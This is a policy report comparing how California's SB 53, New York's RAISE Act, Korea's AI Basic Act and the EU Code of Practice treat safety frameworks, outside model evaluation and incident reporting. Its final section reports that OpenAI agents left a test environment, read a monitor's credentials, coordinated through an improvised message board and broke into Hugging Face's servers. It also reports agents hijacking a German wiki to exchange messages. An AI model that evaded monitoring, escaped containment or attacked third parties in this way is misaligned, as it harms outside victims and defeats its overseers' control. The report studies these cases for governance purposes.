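Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A Seoul signatory's promise to stop therefore becomes a legal duty under the law only if the company includes it in its California framework.

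Developers can also change their frameworks, and they have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. The statute does not require them to publish the change before acting on it, so a company whose model was nearing a threshold could apparently raise the threshold first and explain afterwards. The penalty is also small for the companies concerned. A developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

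New York's legislature first tried to go further with the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required an annual independent audit. The final version dropped both provisions and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states' laws.

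Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

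The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's ten topics almost word for word, but a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles them. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must register with the office and help pay for its work.

### The federal challenge to the state laws

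Both state laws face opposition from the federal government. President Trump's executive order on a national AI policy framework directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the California and New York laws could conflict with this policy. The White House has also urged Congress to override state AI laws.

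An executive order does not itself repeal a state statute, and Cooley advised companies in March 2026 that both laws would stand until Congress or the courts acted. In November New York was still preparing for its law to take effect in January 2027. It had recently begun registering companies, according to the ZDNet Korea article *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026).

SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode both state laws without replacing them, state law would no longer require American developers to publish and follow a framework. They would still have their Seoul commitments and, if they sell in Europe, their duties under the AI Act.

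### South Korea requires a risk programme

South Korea enacted its AI Basic Act on 21 January 2025, eight months after it co-hosted the Seoul summit, and the law took effect a year later. These dates come from *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the law by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The Act's safety duties resemble the first half of the Seoul text. Developers of the largest and most advanced models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Under the official guidelines, they update their assessments every quarter, and risk assessors must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. Requirements for senior approval increase with the level of risk, and developers must reassess the risks after adding safeguards. Eichen notes that the guidelines interpret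 the law and are not binding.

Article 32 of the Act requires developers to submit the results to the science minister, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). They must do so within three months of determining that the law covers a model, or within one month if a later change increases the risk. The ministry can inspect companies and order corrections, even during the grace period for fines. Korea therefore gives a regulator more direct access to risk assessments than California does, but omits the part of the Seoul commitments that would limit what a company may release.

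This could change under a proposal ten lawmakers made in August 2026, which would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. They argued that the current law lacks a separate safety regime for high-risk models, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. In November the national AI strategy committee decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, with a separate law planned for defence and security, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

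### Did the Seoul commitments lead to the laws?

The order of events suggests that the Seoul commitments entered legislation. Companies made the commitments in May 2024, and within two years the EU had a code and two American states had laws built around the same kind of document, a developer's safety framework. The texts also have a similar structure, in which the developer assesses a model, compares the results with a threshold, applies safeguards, assigns responsibility within the company and reports publicly.

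Some of SB 53's wording is also close to that of the Seoul commitments. Seoul signatories promised to take account of "emerging best practice, international standards" and the science of AI risk. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

California's legislators cited gaps in existing voluntary practice as a reason to make frameworks mandatory. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's findings repeat this almost word for word. The voluntary practice also showed that frameworks were feasible.

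But the findings credit the developers and do not mention Seoul. The Seoul negotiators and the California legislature may both have borrowed from OpenAI's and Anthropic's existing policies. If so, the laws would resemble the commitments even if the summit had no influence on the laws.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compared the Code's third draft with what leading AI companies had already committed to or were doing voluntarily. It covered the draft's safety section, which then had 16 commitments, and collected excerpts from companies' public documents that were relevant to the section's measures. The excerpts show how much company precedent there was for the Code to draw on.

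The method has limits as a test of influence. A passage can be relevant to a measure without meeting it, and what a company writes in a public document may differ from what it does. The final Code also has ten safety commitments where the draft had 16, so matches with the draft may not apply to the final version. Most importantly, the comparison cannot show who influenced whom. By 2025 some companies had published frameworks because of Seoul, but they could also read drafts of the Code while revising their policies.

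The Code has since influenced company documents in turn. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released a template for safety frameworks (METR, 2025). It drew mainly on the EU Code's safety chapter and secondarily on the common elements of companies' existing policies. A company that uses the template will have a framework that resembles the Code, regardless of what it promised in Seoul.

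Shared authorship could also explain some of the similarities, since a small community of specialists can carry an idea from one forum to another without any government deciding to build on an earlier text. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names Yoshua Bengio as chair of one of the working groups behind the safety chapter. Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. In California, according to the Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* analysis, the source of SB 53 was three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

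Parts of the Seoul text that companies were less likely to have invented themselves can help separate these explanations. In the last Seoul commitment, companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their risks. Under a very similar provision in the EU Code, companies describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outside input, including from governments, affects the decision to proceed. SB 53 includes outside assessors among its ten topics but gives governments no such role. This suggests that the Seoul text influenced the EU Code more directly than it influenced SB 53.

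New York's law adds little independent evidence because its legislature copied from California. South Korea's law came soon after the summit but omits the threshold and the published framework, the most distinctive parts of the Seoul commitments. The claim that voluntary commitments prepare the way for law is therefore better supported for voluntary practice in general than for the Seoul commitments in particular. The summit probably helped by getting 16 companies to promise to adopt policies that a few already had, but California might have passed much the same law without it.

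### Whether the laws fix a low standard

Writing current practice into law can also make it harder to improve. If legislators require what the leading companies already do, the law mainly affects companies that do less, and the leaders can point to their compliance when critics ask for more. CSET describes the EU Code's safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations worldwide. Such a minimum is useful if regulators later raise it, but companies may also do no more than it requires.

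The state laws are especially open to this objection because they punish a company for breaking its own promises. The Attorney General can more easily enforce a precise threshold and a firm commitment to stop than a vague framework. SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they define and assess their thresholds, but it sets no minimum level of safety for those thresholds, so lawyers may well advise companies to promise less.

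New York's experience also supports the objection. Its legislature voted to ban the deployment of unreasonably dangerous models and to require a yearly audit. Both provisions went beyond California's law, and neither is in New York's final law. California's law gave New York's governor a ready-made, less demanding alternative, although the industry might have defeated the stricter terms anyway.

The objection is weaker against the EU Code. Signatories must keep their framework "state-of-the-art", reassess it at least yearly, and update it if it becomes inadequate. Their duties should therefore become stricter as methods improve, without a new law. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter also urged the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases.

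Even so, the companies have considerable influence over how fast the European standard rises, because the Code defines best practice as what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. If every provider neglected a danger, the definition would give the AI Office little basis for asking for more, though the Office could still rely on the AI Act's own duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

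New York can tighten its rules more easily than California can. New York's new office can issue regulations and consider further reporting or publication requirements. SB 53 gives California's agency no comparable general power, so stronger duties there would probably need another statute.

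## Model testing under law and under voluntary agreements

Safety frameworks depend on tests of what a model can do, and developers run most of those tests themselves. Outsiders examine frontier models either under the AI Act and the EU Code or through voluntary agreements with developers. In the voluntary agreements, developers give access to private evaluators or to AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that usually cannot compel or punish anyone. California and New York only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, so the legal basis for outside examination is mainly European for now.

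| | Outside evaluation under the EU Code | Commission evaluation under Article 92 | Safety institutes | Private evaluators inside companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tester | Developer, using the Code's criteria | Commission | Developer and institute, by agreement | Developer |
| Access | Whatever the evaluation needs | Interfaces, source code or other technical means | Whatever the agreement provides | From a few models and documents to nearly what employees have |
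| Who sees the results | Developer, and the AI Office through the model report | Commission | Developer and institute, which may publish some | Developer and evaluator; the public sees a version the developer may redact |
| Can it delay release? | Yes, because the developer must finish its assessment first, but no official approves the release | Not by itself, though the Commission can separately restrict a model | Only if the developer chooses to wait | Only if the developer chooses to wait |
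| If the developer refuses | It breaks the Code and loses evidence of compliance | Fine under the AI Act | No penalty | No penalty |

### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It does not require outside testers. Under the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions.

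A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one that it has already fully assessed or that was on the market before the Code. Part of the evidence for this is that the new model's benchmark scores are no higher than the earlier model's. The developer can also proceed without outside evaluators if it looked for them early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

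The second exception could be important. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, reported that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Companies have since found several willing partners, which makes it harder to claim that they searched for an evaluator and found none. But an evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, and a group that studies deceptive models may know little about pathogens.

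The Code provides for fairly broad access. Where appropriate, evaluators should get a model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with information such as past test results. They should also have enough computing power and enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission. In return, evaluators need adequate security and must agree to protect confidential information.

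Signatories include any available reports from these evaluators in the model report they send to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The model report arrives around the time of release, so the AI Office will not normally see an outside test early enough to act on it before then. The first draft of the Code might have changed this. It gave the AI Office as an example of a pre-deployment tester, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final text spares a small office a great deal of work, but it does so by letting developers choose their own evaluators.

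### When the Commission tests a model itself

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model, after consulting the AI Board, if the Office's information requests have not produced enough to judge whether the provider complies. The Office can also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts, from that panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation, and their access can extend to source code. The Commission must follow much the same formalities as for an information request.

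Article 92 gives the Commission the power to investigate, but developers do not need to pass a Commission test before they release a model. An ongoing evaluation does not stop a release either. To do that, the Commission would have to use its separate powers to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission must adopt detailed rules on how evaluations work and how it selects experts.

Article 92 gives the AI Office access to the model, and the Office can ask about internal testing and safeguards in a structured dialogue beforehand. The article does not mention interviewing staff or stationing officials at the developer's offices. The Office would therefore have to rely mostly on written answers, complaints and whistleblowers to learn how a company handles warnings from its own engineers.

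### Safety institutes and their network

Governments that cannot legally require access to models for testing have had to ask developers for it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement. In late 2024, the two institutes published joint tests of one model from each company, but they had no power to stop either release.

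The British institute has become a strong tester despite its weak powers. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter cited it to the Commission as an example because it had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind even though it had no regulation to enforce. Developers get free expert help from such a body with little legal risk.

In November 2024 several governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in which the AI Office represents the EU. The members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Call, reproduced by Government.nl, recognises the network's role in making test methods and results "more comparable and accessible" to countries in different regions.

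The network has published joint testing exercises, starting in 2024 with a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. Exercises in 2025 covered several languages and AI agents. The members mainly wanted to improve their testing methods, so the results do not amount to approval of any model. Openly available models suit this work because the institutes do not have to negotiate access or share a company's secrets with one another.

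*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The present network has no such authority.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Most outside tests have taken place shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because severe risks can arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Apollo thinks a test of the finished model could not have caught problems like those behind the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo evaluates models, so it has an interest in the answer.

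The argument applies to the EU Code as well as to voluntary tests. The Code requires signatories to run lighter checks throughout development, but it requires outside evaluators only for the full assessment, which signatories must complete at least before putting a model on the market. Evaluators "embedded" in the company can look at earlier stages.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. It also said it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

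*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

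METR had already been at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held around fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For this study Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could share its main conclusions and indicate what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers cannot check how it reached those conclusions from the evidence.

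Critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has since shown some independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but banks cannot remove those examiners.

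OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms differ. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people inside the company for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control during training, evaluation and internal use.

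Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI starting in early December and published the conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information from the rest of the report. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In exchange, Transluce can disclose what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

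Transluce writes that this is not comparable to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the programme plausibly meets the White House pledge but not Altman's, though he welcomes work that nobody had forced OpenAI to allow. Because the pledges are voluntary, OpenAI can meet only the easier one and face no penalty beyond criticism.

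### What the two declarations of 2026 ask for

In the September Call, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, national leaders ask for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. Developers that signed the Paris Call seven weeks later agreed to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way consistent with "existing practices and arrangements".

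The Paris wording is much weaker. It does not say the evaluation must happen before release, and a company that already works with an outside evaluator could probably keep its promise without changing anything. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, there are also no shared risk limits to test models against. But companies signed it, whereas the September Call is only a demand by governments.

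Two other passages in the Paris Call may prove more useful. The commitment to comply with national safety standards calls for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", without the qualifier "where appropriate". Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. The value of publication will depend on who decides what is sensitive, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that developers will interpret the word broadly.

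### Can confidential results reach a regulator?

The AI Office is in an awkward position in the institutes' network because it can ask the Commission to fine developers, while its partners mostly rely on the same developers' goodwill. A company that lets a British institute test an unreleased model may reasonably wonder whether the AI Office will see the findings.

The Commission cannot use its powers under the AI Act to make a foreign institute hand over a report, because those powers apply to providers. But it can ask the provider for its copy if it needs the report to judge compliance. This seems the better route anyway, because the institute keeps its word and the provider knows what the regulator has seen.

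There is a good argument for letting regulators see such results, since an institute may have tested a model more thoroughly than the AI Office could. A regulator that never learns of a serious finding has to rely on the developer's account. The main argument against is that developers would respond by cooperating less with institutes. They could offer access later, restrict the scope of tests or ask for findings to be delivered orally, which would leave everyone, including the regulator, knowing less.

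How much developers would hold back probably depends on their concerns. After the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in METR's study, White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

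If companies are worried about competitors, a regulator with strict confidentiality duties should be able to see the material at little risk to them. The AI Office has such duties under Article 78 of the AI Act, and the Code applies them to everything that signatories submit. But if companies are worried about fines, confidentiality will not reassure them, because they want to keep the material from the regulator itself.

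An institute could sensibly keep its exploratory work and raw notes, while the developer reports any finding that changes the developer's own assessment of the risks. The Code already comes close to requiring this, because a signatory could hardly justify a model's risks honestly to the AI Office while leaving out a serious warning from an institute.

Information could also flow from the AI Office to the network. The chairs of the safety chapter expect the Office to receive "unique information" from providers and want it to be more active internationally, while respecting trade secrets. The Office can probably share lessons about methods with the network more easily than an individual company's results.

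### When a voluntary test could count as evidence

To rely on a voluntary test as evidence of compliance, the AI Office would need to know which version of the model the evaluators tested, with which safeguards, and how that version differs from the one on sale in Europe. It would also need the evidence behind the evaluators' conclusions. The public version of METR's study does not include enough of that evidence, though the Commission could ask Anthropic for the full version.

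The evaluators' independence and skill also matter. Anthropic's own conditions rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company, and the Code has criteria for expertise and security. The think tank interface has proposed that the AI Office accredit evaluators, which would save it from checking each one's credentials anew and might make developers more willing to share sensitive details. But accreditation would not make their methods consistent. The Frontier Model Forum noted that assessors design their studies differently because technical standards are lacking, so two competent groups could reach different results on the same model.

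Regulators might usefully copy one feature of Transluce's agreement, a list of what the evaluator requested and what the company refused. Such a list would help the AI Office judge how much weight to give a clean result, because finding nothing after six weeks with selected documents is weaker evidence than finding nothing with unrestricted access.

Even a good test supports only a limited claim. The UK institute wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not act as a "certification" that a system is safe, and Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot answer biology questions is unlikely to help a novice make a weapon, but one that can may still be of little practical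 help. A low score is therefore the most useful result for a developer trying to prove compliance, provided the evaluators had enough time and access to bring out the model's abilities.

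## How one incident is reported under several regimes

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents left their test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. At the time, OpenAI had reporting duties or promises under several laws and voluntary texts, but such an event counts as an incident under only some of them.

### The break-in and who learned of it

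*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. The newsletter *AIPolitics 25* (Saunders) reports that the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

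Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the incident publicly. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not yet know whose it was. It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

OpenAI staff found clues in their logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke around 20 July, after Hugging Face had called the FBI. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

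Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's rapporteurs for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, the Chinese business news site Yicai (2026) reported. But on 31 July, Commission officials told Reuters that OpenAI had informed the Commission "bilaterally" before going public, and that Anthropic had done the same after its own models broke into three organisations (Foo, 2026).

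Both accounts can be true, because providers report to the AI Office and the Act doesn't require the Office to pass the news on to members of parliament. Benifei may well have read about it in a blog post when officials at the Office already knew.

### Whether the EU rules covered it

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports.

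The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The definition also refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 concerns models.

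The break-in does not clearly meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. No account of it mentions a death or injury, and a platform for sharing models is probably not critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have caused "serious harm to property" if property includes compromised servers and copied code, but the Act does not specify whether it does. A breach of data protection law might also qualify, depending on whose data the agents reached.

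The EU Code, which OpenAI has signed, is much clearer. Under its safety chapter, signatories must submit an initial report within five days if their model is involved in a serious breach of cybersecurity, which expressly includes cyberattacks. The limit is two days if the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, ten if someone dies, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. For a cybersecurity breach, the period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolution.

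The Code therefore explicitly covers the break-in, while the Act covers it only on a fairly broad reading. Missing the five-day deadline would break the Code, but a fine would depend on the Act's vaguer terms. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents is for high-risk systems, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that it does not address the duty for general-purpose models.

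### A model that OpenAI had not released

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, an internal-only research model was the main driver of the intrusion. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Zhang (2026), writing for the Chinese site Huxiu, argues that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, so a developer might not have to report on a dangerous model it never meant to release.

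Andrš (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warning companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is outside the Act. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble partly supports this view. It treats a model as on the market when its provider builds it into a product or service sold in the EU. It exempts purely internal use only if that use is not essential to serving customers and does not affect people's rights in the Union. A model that was only taking a test would still seem to be exempt, unless its escape affected people in Europe.

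*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may not be reportable. The simplest argument for a duty to report is that a second model, which Stan identifies as OpenAI's then-flagship Sol, took part alongside an unreleased research model. If European customers could already use Sol, OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it, even if the research model carried out most of the break-in. This argument would not apply if the research model had acted alone, although the damage to Hugging Face might have been the same.

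OpenAI also had this duty during the grace period, when the Commission could not yet enforce it. It is uncertain whether the Commission could now punish a company for a report that was late in July. It would have a stronger case if the report was still missing or incomplete after 2 August, because the failure would then have continued into the period when the Commission could impose fines.

### Whether the American state laws covered it

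In California, SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law applies to models above a threshold of computing power and does not limit these reports to models on the market, so they can cover an unreleased research model.

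California's definition of an incident is much narrower than the Code's. Unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only at the statute's high thresholds for casualties and damage. A large break-in that hurts nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage fits none of these categories.

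The remaining category fits better. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents communicated through an improvised message board and, as Constantin reports, read stored credentials for the tool that had raised the June alert. The company was testing their hacking, not their willingness to deceive it. California could argue that this conduct meets the definition. OpenAI could reply that getting past a barrier is not deception, or that the agents were trying to improve their test result and showed no increased risk of catastrophe.

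New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it was not yet in force in July. The definition of an incident in its final version comes from California, so the same event next year would raise the same doubt, and the company's lawyers would have less time to resolve it.

### What the voluntary texts asked for

Under the Hiroshima code, developers should "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents", including with governments, other companies, academics and civil society. The code does not define an incident, name an authority to receive the report or set a deadline. OpenAI's blog post and its private notice to the Commission would probably both count, and so would a much later and vaguer account.

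OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the Paris Call, which came almost four months after the break-in. In the text that Government.nl published, the signatories say they are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning, and call the deployment of "rapid alert systems" essential. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers to raise concerns about systemic risks.

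The Call's wording is more cautious on details. Signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other signs of serious harm to come. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. None of this obliges a company to alert anyone by a deadline. But the Call's scope fits the July case better than any of the legal definitions do, because it covers both the break-in and the loss of control behind it, and would also cover warnings like those of May and June.

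### The timeline

Time in the table is measured from 18 July, the earliest day OpenAI staff are known to have found clues that their agents were involved. The deadlines in the last column would apply if each rule covered the event and its clock started that day.

| Day | Date in 2026 | What happened | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| About −50 | Late May | OpenAI team sees models under test reaching the internet | |
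| −21 | 27 June | Monitoring tool raises an alert; evaluation continues | |
| −7 to −5 | 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| −2 | 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure | |
| 0 | 18 July | OpenAI staff start finding clues in their logs | |
| 1 | 19 July | | SB 53, if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
| 2 | 20 July | The two companies first speak, around this date | EU Code, critical infrastructure |
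| 3 | 21 July | OpenAI tells the public, having already told the Commission | RAISE Act, had it been in force |
| 5 | 23 July | | EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach |
| 10 | 28 July | | EU Code, death |
| 15 | 2 August | Commission's enforcement powers begin | EU Code, other listed harms; SB 53, all other incidents |
| 39 | 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | |
| 114 | 9 November | OpenAI and Hugging Face sign the Paris Call | No deadline |

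On these dates, OpenAI told the Commission within the Code's five-day limit. But the limit runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, which favours the company. The agents had finished with Hugging Face five days before day 0, and a company with weaker monitoring would have started counting later still, or never. The count could also be less favourable to OpenAI if the June alert had given staff enough information to work out what the agents were doing.

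### What OpenAI is known to have filed

It is less clear what the Commission received. Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the AI Office, and the officials quoted by Foo expected more information to follow. Neither account shows that OpenAI submitted a formal report under Article 55 by day 5, or that its first notice contained what the Code requires. The AI Office later asked for more information. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so outsiders would not necessarily know whether OpenAI filed one there.

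Two other OpenAI incidents complicate this picture. In May, thousands of its agents allegedly ignored instructions, took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. On 7 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report on this, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, he would not give the date of the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether it met the "without undue delay" standard.

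A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a further security incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew of the incident and was in touch with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear on how severe an incident must be before it must be reported.

OpenAI therefore disclosed one case privately, formally reported another and made no formal report of the third. This may be because the cases differed in severity, or because the reporting threshold is so uncertain that a company has to guess. Only the Commission has seen enough to judge between these explanations.

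### What a common system would have changed

In July, earlier contact between the two companies would probably have helped most, but none of the deadlines provides for it. The AI-specific duties all fall on the developer, but Hugging Face found out first. It had identified the intruder as an autonomous AI system by 16 July at the latest, while OpenAI had the logs that could explain the attack. A confidential alert asking the main developers to check their running evaluations might have put the two companies in touch a few days sooner. The Paris Call could support such an alert, because it covers sharing between companies as well as with governments. The gain might have been small, though, because the agents had stopped by 13 July and Hugging Face's blog post was already a public warning.

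Agreement on classification would have made a bigger difference to the legal position. OpenAI writes that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only after further investigation as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies, which their developer did not intend. Under the EU Code, the first description is enough to require a report. Under SB 53, a security breach without injury or enormous damage is not an incident, so the duty to report could depend on the second description. Authorities could avoid this problem by recording the harm and the cause separately. They could require a report based on the harm alone and add the cause once it is known. The AI Office could then group the wiki, the break-in and similar cases by cause, even where the damage differed.

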